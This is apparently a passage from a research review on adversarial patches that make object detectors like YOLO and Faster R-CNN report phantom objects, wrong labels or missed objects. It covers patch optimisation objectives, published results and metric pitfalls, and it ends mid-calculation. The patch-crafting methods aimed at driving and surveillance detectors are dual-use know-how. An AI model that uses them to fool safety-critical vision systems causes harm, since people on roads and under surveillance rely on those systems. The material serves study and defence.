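# Adversarial patches that make object detectors report false objects, wrong labels or shifted boxes

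## How an object detector works and what a patch can make it report

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. Driver-assistance and surveillance systems use detectors to identify and locate objects in front of a camera. An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to change the network's output. It can be printed as a sticker or poster. Brown, Mané and colleagues demonstrated the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) on image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole picture. When they put a printed patch on a table next to a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

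A detector offers an attacker more targets than a classifier does, because it outputs many boxes for one image, each with its own position, size, label and score. A patch may make the detector report a car on an empty road, or keep the box around a real car but give it the wrong label. How the detector turns pixels into boxes determines what a patch can do and from how far away.

### Shared features and the receptive field

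Faster R-CNN, YOLO and DETR, the three detector families that matter most here, all begin with a convolutional network. A convolution slides a small filter, often 3 by 3, over its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A stack of these layers, with subsampling in between, turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors called the feature map. All later steps, including scoring regions, labeling them and placing their edges, use this map, so a patch that disturbs it can disturb all of them.

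The value at one grid position depends on only part of the picture, called its receptive field. The architecture determines the field's size. Each further layer widens it by a fixed amount, and subsampling multiplies it. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) gives 228 pixels for one version of its detector, on images rescaled to 600 pixels on the shorter side. A score computed at one position of that feature map therefore cannot depend directly on a pixel more than about 114 pixels to the left or right of it.

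In practice most of the influence comes from a smaller area. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a central pixel reaches the output along many paths through the network and a pixel at the edge along very few, so that influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian curve. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field, as opposed to the theoretical one. With n layers the theoretical field grows in proportion to n, the effective field only in proportion to √n. In a network that labels street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after it. (The word is a trap: Ren and colleagues write "effective" for what Luo and colleagues call theoretical, as does *What are the Receptive,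 Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017).)

The effective receptive field indicates where a patch has the most influence, but only the theoretical receptive field gives the distance beyond which a patch cannot directly affect a feature. Luo and colleagues measured influence as a derivative, the response to a small change in a pixel, averaged over many inputs. A patch makes large changes, and an optimiser has searched for the pixel values with the most effect.

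### Two stages: Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that may hold an object and then labels them. The design is from 2015, and the 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still uses it to explain how a network can learn to propose regions.

The region proposal network (RPN) makes up the first stage. It slides a 3 by 3 window over the feature map, and at each position it evaluates nine reference boxes, the anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gives a map of about 60 by 40 positions and so roughly 20,000 anchors. For every anchor the RPN outputs an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the anchor holds an object of any class at all, as against background. It also outputs four corrections, dx, dy, dw and dh. They turn an anchor with centre (xₐ, yₐ), width wₐ and height hₐ into a proposal with centre (x, y), width w and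 height h:

x = xₐ + wₐ · dx  and  y = yₐ + hₐ · dy

w = wₐ · exp(dw)  and  h = hₐ · exp(dh)

Training requires a measure of how well two boxes agree. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Ren and colleagues count an anchor as positive if its IoU with a real object's box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. Of the remaining anchors, those with an IoU below 0.3 for every object are negative, and the rest are not used in training. The loss includes the box corrections only for positive anchors, so training does not constrain the corrections over empty background.

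Because many proposals cover the same object, Faster R-CNN ranks them by objectness and deletes any that overlaps a higher-ranking one with an IoU above 0.7, which leaves about 2,000. At test time it can pass as few as the top 300 to the second stage, which pools the shared features inside each proposal. A class head then scores the proposal for every class, and a box regressor adjusts its edges a second time. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes training the two stages jointly on one objective, with a class term and a box term for each stage. An attacker who can compute gradients through the detector can reuse all four terms with targets they choose.

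The ranking puts proposals from the whole image into one list, so a patch could also affect a real object indirectly. By creating enough high-scoring proposals, it could in principle push the object out of the top 300, even if the object is too far from the patch for the receptive field to cover both.

### One stage: YOLO

YOLO, short for "you only look once", has no separate proposal stage. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced its second version, YOLOv2. The network reduces the image by a factor of 32, so an input of 608 by 608 pixels becomes a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Each cell predicts five boxes. Each box has 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one for objectness, and 80 class probabilities, one for each class in COCO, a standard benchmark of photographs with labelled objects. That makes 425 numbers per cell, so the whole output is a block of 19 × 19 × 425 numbers that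 describes 1,805 candidate boxes.

Objectness means something slightly different here than in Faster R-CNN. Redmon and Farhadi train it to predict the IoU between the candidate box and a real object, and they define the class probabilities as conditional on an object being present. A box's score for a class is its objectness multiplied by the probability of that class.

YOLOv2 also differs from the RPN in where it can place a box. It starts from five typical box shapes, which Redmon and Farhadi obtained by clustering the boxes in the training data, and it scales width and height exponentially, as the RPN does. But a logistic function keeps the centre of each box inside its own cell, whereas the RPN's formulas allow an anchor to end up anywhere in the image. To shift the reported centre by much more than the width of a cell (32 pixels), an attacker therefore has to make a candidate from another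 cell score higher than the one that fits the object.

Later versions of YOLO added finer grids. YOLOv3, explained in *YOLO* (2022), predicts three boxes per cell on grids of 52, 26 and 13 cells a side, for a total of 10,647 candidate boxes.

### From candidates to a final list

Nearly all candidates are background. The detector drops every box whose score is below a confidence threshold, a number that the operator sets. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used a threshold of 0.1 on YOLOv2's product of objectness and highest class probability. Suppose that a box on a bare wall has an objectness of 0.22 and a probability of 0.55 for "stop sign". Its score is

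0.22 × 0.55 = 0.121

and the detector reports a stop sign, even though the objectness alone is low. Eykholt and colleagues designed their loss for false stop signs around this arithmetic. It raises the objectness of a box until it passes 0.2 and then turns to the class probability; once that exceeds 0.5, the box clears the threshold.

Whether the detector reports a box therefore depends partly on the threshold. The same box would be dropped at 0.25, which Eykholt and colleagues give as the default for YOLOv2. If its objectness were 0.05, its score would not reach 0.1 even with a class probability of 1. A success rate for false objects is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

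The boxes that remain usually include several for each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the surplus. In the greedy form that Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, set out, it has three steps:

1. Move the box with the highest score to the final list.
2. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Repeat with the boxes that are left, until there are none.

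Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 50 pixels to the right of the other, share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. At a limit of 0.3, the default in two of the detectors that Bodla and colleagues tested, the detector discards the lower-scoring box, but at 0.5 it keeps both.

In this final step, NMS runs on each class separately. A false "truck" box does not delete a correct "car" box in the same place, so an attacker who wants only the wrong label to appear must also push the correct label's score below the threshold. Within one class, a false box with a high score can delete a correct box that overlaps it. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of boxes, which attackers can exploit to slow the detector. Soft-NMS, a variant by Bodla and colleagues, lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. *Generalizing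 Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) presents greedy NMS and Soft-NMS as one algorithm with different pruning functions.

### Mean average precision

The standard accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator ranks all the boxes reported on the test images by confidence. A box is correct if its IoU with a real object of that class reaches a set threshold. If several boxes match the same object, only the highest-ranked one counts as correct, and the others are false positives. At each point down the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision summarises precision across the levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. The older benchmark PASCAL VOC traditionally uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while COCO averages the result over thresholds from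 0.5 to 0.95. Missed objects and false boxes can both lower mAP, so a reader cannot tell from a lower score alone which of the two a patch caused.

Ren and colleagues measured how much each of the RPN's outputs contributed to mAP. They kept a trained second stage fixed and changed only the proposals it received at test time. With the 100 proposals of highest objectness, mAP on PASCAL VOC was 55.1%. With 100 proposals drawn at random, it was 44.6%, but with 1,000 random proposals it recovered to 55.8%. Objectness matters because it lets the detector discard almost all candidate boxes. Without the box corrections, mAP for 300 proposals fell from 56.8% to 52.1%.

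### Detectors without NMS

Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced DETR in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). It uses neither anchors nor NMS. It starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, and the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) reports that it uses 100 of them for COCO. A transformer, a network in which every element can draw on every other through "attention", combines the queries with features from the entire image. Each query then yields either one labeled box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one query, choosing the pairs that give the smallest total error in labels and boxes. All other queries are trained to answer "no object", so a second box on the same object raises the loss. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) attributes the absence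 of duplicates to this pairing together with the attention among queries. An attacker cannot make DETR output more boxes than it has queries, but attention spans the whole image, so no receptive field limits how far away a patch can act.

### How an attacker makes a patch

Earlier attacks on neural networks mostly added faint noise to every pixel of an image. *DPatch* (2018), an early paper on patches against detectors, notes that this is hardly feasible against a webcam or a car, where the attacker controls objects in the scene and has no access to the image file. A patch is visible, but it stays in one place. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, express the difference with a mask m that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. If x is the original image, p the patch pixels and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, the attacked image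 is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Outside the mask nothing changes, and inside it the pixels can take any value that the image format allows.

To find p, the attacker runs something like ordinary training in which the network's weights stay fixed and the patch pixels change. The general objective is

minimise over p:  E [ L( f( A(p, x, l, t) ), y* ) ]

Here A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. The detector f processes the result, and the loss L measures how far its output is from y*, the output the attacker wants. The expectation E averages this loss over random images, locations and transformations. Brown and colleagues used this objective for classifiers, with the negative logarithm of the target class's probability as the loss. For a detector, L must account for many boxes at once, which Sharma and colleagues give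 as the reason patches for classifiers usually fail on detectors.

Averaging over images makes a patch universal, meaning that it should work in scenes the attacker has never photographed. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the average over transformations, under the name expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step of the optimisation, the program draws new random angles, sizes, lighting conditions and noise, applies them, and computes the gradient through them. For physical objects, Athalye and colleagues also simulated the printer's colour errors. Their 3D-printed turtle was classified as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and their printed baseball as "espresso" in 59 of 100. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so a patch meant for one fixed camera can use a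 smaller perturbation than one that must work from a moving car.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack that uses them is called white-box. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes one who sends inputs to the model, records the outputs and trains a substitute model on them. An attacker can also optimise the patch on other models and rely on it transferring to the target. Brown and colleagues did this when they trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. Guesmi and colleagues would call that grey-box, but black-box is the more useful name for any attack made without the target's weights. Vendors rarely publish the weights of commercial systems, so black-box results are more relevant to those systems.

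### What the patch has to change

The goals of an attack on a detector differ in which part of the output the patch must alter.

| Goal | What goes wrong | Output that the patch must change |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | The detector reports an object that is not there | Objectness and one class probability of a background box, up until their product passes the threshold |
| Wrong label (relabelling) | A real object appears under another class | Class probabilities: the wrong class up, the right one down, with objectness still high |
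| Shifted box | The box of a real object is misplaced or has the wrong size | Box corrections, or the scores of rival candidates, so that a badly placed box survives NMS |
| Flood of boxes (latency attack) | Processing slows down, with or without false objects in the final list | Scores of as many candidates as possible, up past the threshold |
| Suppression from a distance | A real object that the patch does not touch goes missing | Objectness or class scores of boxes elsewhere in the image, down below the threshold |

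Other names for the phantom-object attack include creation, appearing, fabrication and false-positive attack. The goals can overlap. A flood consists of phantom candidates, and a phantom of the right class in the right place can displace a correct box through NMS. Hiding an object by putting a patch on it, as Eykholt and colleagues did when they covered a stop sign with a poster, is a separate problem because the patch replaces part of the surface that the detector needs to recognise.

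In 2017, Brown and colleagues did not expect a patch to be able to suppress detections of objects at a distance from it. They thought their patch fooled classifiers by being more salient than any real object, since a classifier has to settle on the most salient item in a picture. A detector can report several items, so they predicted that it would label a toaster patch as a toaster without affecting its other detections. Detector architectures give reason to doubt this prediction, because neighbouring boxes draw on overlapping receptive fields, proposals from the whole image compete for a limited number of places in Faster R-CNN, and attention connects every region with every other in DETR.

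## Benchmark experiments on region proposals, with DPatch and its re-test

Brown and colleagues' toaster patch did leave a detector's other detections alone. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues pasted it into photographs and ran Faster R-CNN on them, and the detector went on finding and naming the real objects correctly. (It could probably not have reported a toaster in any case. The detectors in the paper have only the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, and toaster is not one of them.)

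Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of regions that Faster R-CNN scores, about 20,000, many of which do not include the patch. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch for a single label, and that objective does not lower the objectness of a region around, for example, a dog on the far side of the picture. To disable a detector, a patch has to change which regions the detector picks as well as how it labels them.

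### Replacing the ground truth

In ordinary training, the loss compares the detector's output with the ground truth, meaning the boxes and labels that human annotators have drawn. To make a DPatch, Liu and colleagues delete the annotations and put a single entry in their place, which consists of the patch's own box and a class label of their choice. For a patch of 40 by 40 pixels in the top left corner that should pass for a person, the entry is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15], where 15 is the number of the class "person". The objective for this targeted attack is

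minimise over P:  E [ L( A(x, s, P); yₜ, Bₜ ) ]

Here P is the patch, s its position, yₜ the target label and Bₜ the patch's box. The loss L is the detector's training loss, including both its class and box terms.

With this ground truth, a region around a real dog counts as background, because the patch is the only object listed. The loss falls if the dog's region gets a lower objectness score, or if a region on the patch gets a higher score, the target label and a well-fitting box. In Faster R-CNN, the RPN's proposals should therefore gather on the patch, so that the second stage has nothing else to label. In YOLO, the grid cell that contains the patch should get a higher confidence than any cell with a real object.

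In an untargeted attack, it does not matter what the detector reports as long as it is wrong. The formula in *DPatch* uses the true labels ŷ and the true boxes B̂ and makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise over P:  E [ L( A(x, s, P); ŷ, B̂ ) ]

The training procedure in the same paper instead replaces the ground truth with the patch's box again and labels that box 0, which is the background in the numbering that makes "person" 15. In practice, both versions of DPatch therefore steer the detector towards an invented answer rather than directly away from the correct one. This mattered when others repeated the experiment.

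### Results on PASCAL VOC

Without a patch, Faster R-CNN with the ResNet101 backbone reached a mAP of 70.0% on PASCAL VOC 2007, and YOLO reached 65.7%. An untargeted patch reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 2.9%, and a patch of only 20 by 20 pixels with the target class "tv" reduced it to 0.98%. Reaching 0.98% took 200,000 training iterations. The mAP was still 50.2% after 40,000 iterations and 10.4% after 120,000.

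The paper's numbers are not entirely consistent. The text gives a mAP of 0 after the untargeted attack for both YOLO and Faster R-CNN with another backbone, VGG16. The table also gives 0.00 for YOLO, but the 20 class values in that row average 3.4%. For the "tv" patch, the stated mAP is 0.98%, but the class values in the final table average 1.44%. They do average 0.98% in an earlier version of the table, which has lower values for sofa and potted plant. Detection collapses by any of these figures, but a difference of a point or two between patches is not strong evidence that one patch works better.

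The choice of target class mattered far more. After the same 200,000 iterations, mAP was 0.38% with "cow" as the target, 24.72% with "bike" and 33.50% with "boat". The following table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) for five classes, in per cent.

| Class | No patch | Untargeted patch | "tv" patch | "bike" patch | "cow" patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plane | 72.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 22.66 | 0.10 |
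| bike | 74.31 | 3.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| cow | 76.31 | 10.60 | 0.02 | 30.55 | 4.57 |
| person | 69.88 | 1.69 | 9.09 | 23.02 | 0.21 |
| tv | 65.31 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 31.85 | 0.00 |
| Mean of all 20 classes, as stated | 70.01 | 2.90 | 0.98 | 24.72 | 0.38 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a television works well as a target because it is rectangular like a region proposal, whereas a bike has an irregular outline that the RPN cannot easily enclose. That does not explain why the cow, which is hardly rectangular, did best of the four targets. They also observed that the bike patch's class loss fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 iterations, while its box loss stayed higher. The patch had therefore made the unchanged detector report a bike but not locate it accurately.

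The patch's size and position made little difference. Patches of 20, 40 and 80 pixels a side with the target "cow" reduced mean average precision to 0.38%, 0.36% and 0.29%. With a bike patch, it was 24.79% at random positions and 24.72% in a fixed corner. Liu and colleagues say position matters little because Faster R-CNN draws proposals from the whole image, so they will include the patch wherever it is.

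DPatch also tests whether patches transfer between detectors. A patch optimised on YOLO reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 1.72%. A patch optimised on Faster R-CNN reduced the mAP of YOLO to 0.02%, which is oddly lower than the 1.85% achieved by a targeted patch optimised on YOLO itself. Transfer between datasets was weaker, and a patch from COCO left a mAP of 28.00% on PASCAL VOC.

As direct evidence for the mechanism, Liu and colleagues mapped where the detector's regions of interest fall. The regions are spread over most of the image without a patch, but cluster in the upper left corner when a patch is placed there. The maps cover the detector's first stage, before it assigns labels or mAP is calculated, and are consistent with the patch drawing proposals away from real objects. They do not measure how many real objects the detector would miss across the test set.

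### What mean average precision hides

A low mAP need not mean that the detector has stopped finding objects. Suppose that each of N test images contains one object of a certain class and that the detector finds all of them. A patch adds m false boxes of the same class to every image, all with higher scores than the correct boxes. The ranking then begins with mN false boxes. After the k-th correct box, precision is

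k / (mN + k)

This rises with k and reaches 1/(1 + m) at the last object. PASCAL VOC takes, for each level of recall, the highest precision at that level or any higher one. The last value is the highest, so it applies to every level, and

AP = 1 / (1 + m)

With 100 images and three false boxes in each, the first correct box is at rank 301 and the last at rank 400. AP is 25%, even though the detector found every object.

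The false boxes can lower AP even in images without the real objects, since the ranking covers the whole test set. If a class occurs once in every 20 images, one false box per image gives 20 false boxes per real object, and AP drops to 1/21, or 4.8%. But false boxes that rank below all the correct ones don't lower AP.

The score can also understate an attack because it is a mean over classes. A patch that only creates false boxes of one class can lower it by at most 5 points on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, and by at most 1.25 points on COCO, which has 80, even if it succeeds in every image.

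*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) raises the first of these problems for patches meant to hide faces. If the detector reports fake faces on the patch, they count as false positives and make AP small, even though an attacker who wanted to hide real faces without false alarms has failed. Face detection has only one class, so the false boxes have their full effect on AP. In *Carpet-bombing patch*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) suspect the same problem with DPatch, attributing its success to a salient patch that produces false positives.

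The class values in the table fit the suspicion well for the target class. With the "cow" patch, the AP for cow was 4.57%, which corresponds to about 21 false cows per real one. The patch was in every test image and cows are in few of them, so one false cow per image could account for roughly that number, and the detector may still have found every real cow. The "bike" patch likewise lowered the AP for bike to 0.01%, while all other classes kept at least 8%.

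This explanation fails for the remaining classes. False "tv" boxes do not enter the ranking for planes, yet the "tv" patch lowered the AP for planes from 72.60% to 0.02%. False plane boxes alone could cause this drop only if there were about 5,000 of them for each real plane. The bike patch lowered the detector's mAP by 45.3 points, and the class "bike" can account for at most 3.7 of them.

Some of the low values indicate how many objects the detector lost. The 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC computes AP as the mean precision at eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so each level contributes at most 1/11, or 9.09%. Under the "tv" patch, AP was exactly 9.09% for both person and dog. The highest-ranked box was probably correct, which gives a precision of 1 at recall 0, and recall probably never reached 0.1. The detector would then have given the right label to fewer than a tenth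 of the people. False person boxes don't explain the low AP, because ranking them above the correct ones would have lowered the precision at recall 0.

A drop in mAP does not show whether the detector missed the other objects or mislabelled them. An earlier version of *DPatch* includes pictures of both. With the "tv" patch, Faster R-CNN reported only the patch. With the "bike" patch, it still drew several boxes across the image but labelled them all "bike", so some of the loss in other classes may have been due to mislabelling.

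### Lee and Kolter's re-test with valid colours

DPatch removed correct detections, but with pixel values that no camera could record. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) point out that Liu and colleagues never clipped the patch to the range of valid colours. Colour channels run from 0 to 1 on Lee and Kolter's scale, but without clipping an optimiser can set a pixel to 7 or −30, which produces a response in the first layer that no printed surface could cause. This may also be why the patches transferred so well between detectors, since an extreme enough input could disrupt almost any convolutional network, whatever pattern it forms. A benchmark that pastes numbers into an image array can include such a patch, but the resulting mAP does not show how well a printed sticker would work.

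Lee and Kolter repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with COCO images of 416 by 416 pixels, and compared it with a simpler one of their own. They keep the true labels and boxes y and push the loss J up, which is what the untargeted formula in *DPatch* calls for but its procedure does not do. Each update of the patch δ is

δ ← clip₀,₁ ( δ + α · sign( ∇ J ) )

The gradient ∇J shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same step α. Clipping then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The experiment ran 300,000 iterations and kept the best of five random starts, in case the optimiser got stuck in a poor solution.

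They report mAP in per cent at three confidence thresholds, because the threshold alone changes the clean score by almost 15 points.

| Patch | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
| Lee and Kolter, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

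With valid colours, DPatch lowers the detector's mAP by 15.8 points at the lowest threshold, and Lee and Kolter's patch lowers it by 41.6. Lee and Kolter describe the clipped DPatch as only marginally better than a random image. Their headline claim, that mAP drops from 55.4% to single digits, is also a little generous. It compares the clean detector at a threshold of 0.001 with the attacked detector at 0.5, where the clean detector had 40.9%.

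The two halves of the table differ in more than clipping. In the unclipped runs, the patch measured 120 by 120 pixels and stayed in the top left corner. In the clipped runs, it also changed position, shrank to as little as 80 by 80 pixels, rotated by up to 10 degrees and varied in brightness. These harder conditions could explain part of why DPatch did worse in the clipped runs (39.6%, compared with 9.21% unclipped). Comparing the two methods within each half is safer, since both faced the same conditions. The patches were also large, covering about 8% of the image at 120 pixels a side.

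Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch is weak because of how YOLO assigns objects to grid cells. DPatch's ground truth lies entirely on the patch, and therefore in one cell, so the candidate box responsible for that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is low. Boxes around real objects add little to it, because they may raise the objectness term but incur no penalty for their position or labels. If the true labels are used as ground truth instead, every cell that overlaps a real object contributes to the loss, which is highest when the detector misses all the objects.

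This account is a conjecture about YOLO, and they did not test it on Faster R-CNN, the detector for which *DPatch* reports clustered proposals. It is supported by the observation that YOLOv3 often detected the clipped DPatch with high confidence and kept its other detections. In those cases the patch failed to make other objects vanish but succeeded in creating a phantom object, an effect that mAP over 80 classes barely reflects.

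False boxes probably contributed to Lee and Kolter's result too. Their clipped patch developed zebra stripes, and zebra had the lowest AP of any class at the 0.001 threshold, 1.27%, as would be expected if YOLOv3 reported the patch as a zebra in many images. False zebra boxes cannot explain why the best of the 80 classes had an AP of only 34.69%, compared with 87.61% for the best class without a patch. Lee and Kolter also plotted confidence scores before NMS and found that the clipped patch attracted most of the candidate boxes, but the plots come from individual images.

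Lee and Kolter then printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam that fed YOLOv3 in real time. Under natural light, YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects that the patch did not touch, including moving ones, as long as the patch was steady. The effect weakened with distance. With the patch at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress objects farther away, and it failed on those that the detector reported with enough confidence. They believed this was the first physical demonstration of its kind. They give no success rate, number of trials or distances, so the webcam trial shows that a printed patch can work but not how often.

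### Later re-implementations and separate error rates

Labarbarie and colleagues ran a more informative benchmark in 2022, using valid colours and leaving false boxes on the patch out of the score. They took this correction of mAP from *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019). They placed a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in a corner of PASCAL VOC images, chose only images in which it covered no object, and removed all detections that overlapped it. YOLOv2 scored 72.77% without a patch, 52.29% with Saha and colleagues' attack, which works on the detector's output, and 59.04% with Labarbarie and colleagues' own, which only disturbs the features of the backbone network. These losses of 14 to 20 points are much smaller than the collapse in *DPatch*, but they are still substantial, and false boxes on the patch cannot explain them.

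The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library, includes both original attacks and calls Lee and Kolter's method Robust DPatch. *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, from the attack-testing platform Armory, lists results for Robust DPatch on only 31 images of street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. It gives two values for most measures, and the figures here are the first of each pair. With the patch, mAP fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and the true-positive rate from 0.75 to 0.67. The share of real objects that disappeared rose from 0.19 to 0.27 (about one more object in twelve), and false boxes rose from 3.97 to 4.48 per image (about one more for every two images). The misclassification rate stayed at 0.06.

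In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) ran ART's DPatch against YOLOv3 and Robust DPatch against Faster R-CNN, with the patch on the object. They measured the detector's confidence in five objects, including a cup, a stop sign and a car 33 centimetres long.

| Attack and detector | No patch | Patch pasted into the image | Same patch printed |
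|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Robust DPatch, Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Printing removed most of the patches' effect, even on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. Biton and colleagues conclude that digital patches do not work in the physical world. But they kept ART's default of at most 1,000 iterations, while Liu and colleagues had used 200,000 and Lee and Kolter 300,000. The patches may therefore have been undertrained.

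DPatch worked much better when they instead projected the patch onto the object with a video projector and optimised it on what the camera recorded. YOLOv3's confidence fell to 0 for the stop sign and 0.16 for the car, compared with 1.00 and 0.96 with the printed patches. A patch optimised this way contains only colours that the projector can produce and the camera can record, which avoids the flaw in the original experiment. However, both objects stood 1.5 metres from the camera, a distance that favoured the attack. In a separate series of runs on the car, the median drop in confidence was 76.5% at that distance but only 0.65% at half a metre, and beyond 1.5 metres YOLOv3 no longer detected the car even without a patch.

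Several papers have since replaced or supplemented mAP with counts of each kind of error. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports disappearances, hallucinations and misclassifications separately, all at a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU threshold of 0.5. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) gives separate rates for patches that hide products, create false ones or alter their labels. An alteration counts only if the original object disappears and the target class appears. The paper also scores whether a false box has a plausible size, because an anomaly detector would probably catch an absurdly small one.

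Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, set a stricter standard for patches on pedestrians, counting an attack as successful only if no box touches the person at all. They show images in which mAP is almost zero although no person has gone completely undetected. In some, the patch has broken one good box into several overlapping fragments, and in others it has left a single box around the upper body with an IoU below 0.5. They argue that a car would brake in either case, which assumes that the rest of the driving system treats a badly placed box much like a good one. Their patch met the stricter standard in up to 52% of images on detectors that it was not optimised for. This success rate cannot measure box-shifting attacks, because a box displaced by most of a person's width still touches the person and counts as a failed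 attack.

Work from 2026 has tested a somewhat wider range of detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports strong suppression on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and "substantial" suppression on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. It judges success on the untransformed image, because an average over random transformations can improve while the detector still finds the object in the ordinary camera view. The newest of these detectors dates from 2021, and the patches aim to suppress objects, so the results provide little evidence about phantom boxes on current detectors. The attacks are also hard to rank against each other. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) consider a thorough comparison of the published methods nearly impossible because there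 is no standard evaluation.

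## Controlled experiments on patches placed away from the object

A patch in one corner of a picture can lower a detector's average precision for dogs elsewhere in two ways. It can change the features the detector uses to compute a real dog's box, so that the box gets low confidence or a wrong label, or it can add false dogs with higher confidence than the real ones. An experiment on off-object patches, which do not overlap the object, therefore has to exclude false boxes from the score.

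As Saha and colleagues note in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, the receptive field of each output in a deep detector can cover the entire image. Detectors learn to use an object's surroundings during training because they help identify it. The older detector R-CNN ran its network separately on each candidate region, so pixels outside a region could not affect its result, but R-CNN was slower and less accurate.

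Pixels far from an object normally have little influence on its box, but an optimiser can find a pattern that makes up for this by producing unusually strong activations. These spread further with each layer until they reach the grid positions where the detector predicts the object.

### A corner patch on YOLOv2

Saha and colleagues pasted a 100 by 100 pixel patch into the top left corner of 416 by 416 pixel images, covering less than 6% of each image. They attacked each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes separately, using only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch.

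The attack works on YOLOv2's class probability alone, not on objectness. For a class c, it solves

maximise over z:  Σ − log P( c | object )

where z is the patch and the sum runs over all grid positions that match a real object of class c. The optimiser starts from a black patch and clips the pixels to valid colours after every step. This objective gives it no reason to create false boxes. As a further precaution, Saha and colleagues removed false positives at the patch before computing average precision.

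With a new patch for each image, mAP fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. A white patch in the same place gave 76.33% and random noise 76.20%, so merely having something in the corner does not explain the drop. Universal patches, one per class, were optimised on half of the images and reduced mAP on the other half from 76.85% to 56.24%. Their effect varied greatly by class. Average precision fell from 79.25% to 29.66% for aeroplanes, but only from 77.39% to 77.12% for dining tables.

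Smaller patches were much less effective. With a universal patch of 75 by 75 pixels, mAP was 72.25%, and with one of 50 by 50 pixels it was 76.47%, almost the clean score. On street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset, universal patches lowered average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

The clearest evidence that the patch acts through the receptive field comes from a modified YOLOv2. Saha and colleagues shrank all filters after the sixteenth layer to 1 by 1, so that these layers could no longer combine information from neighbouring positions. With this narrower receptive field, the attack had no effect, and the detector scored 59.55% without a patch and 59.57% with one. The change also lowered the detector's clean accuracy by more than 17 points.

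Saha and colleagues call their attack "blindness", but some of the lost objects may have received a wrong label. The class probabilities of a YOLOv2 box add up to 1. Suppose that the patch pushes "person" to zero and leaves the objectness at 0.5. One of the other 19 classes must then have a probability of at least 1/19, so the box scores at least

0.5 × 1/19 ≈ 0.026

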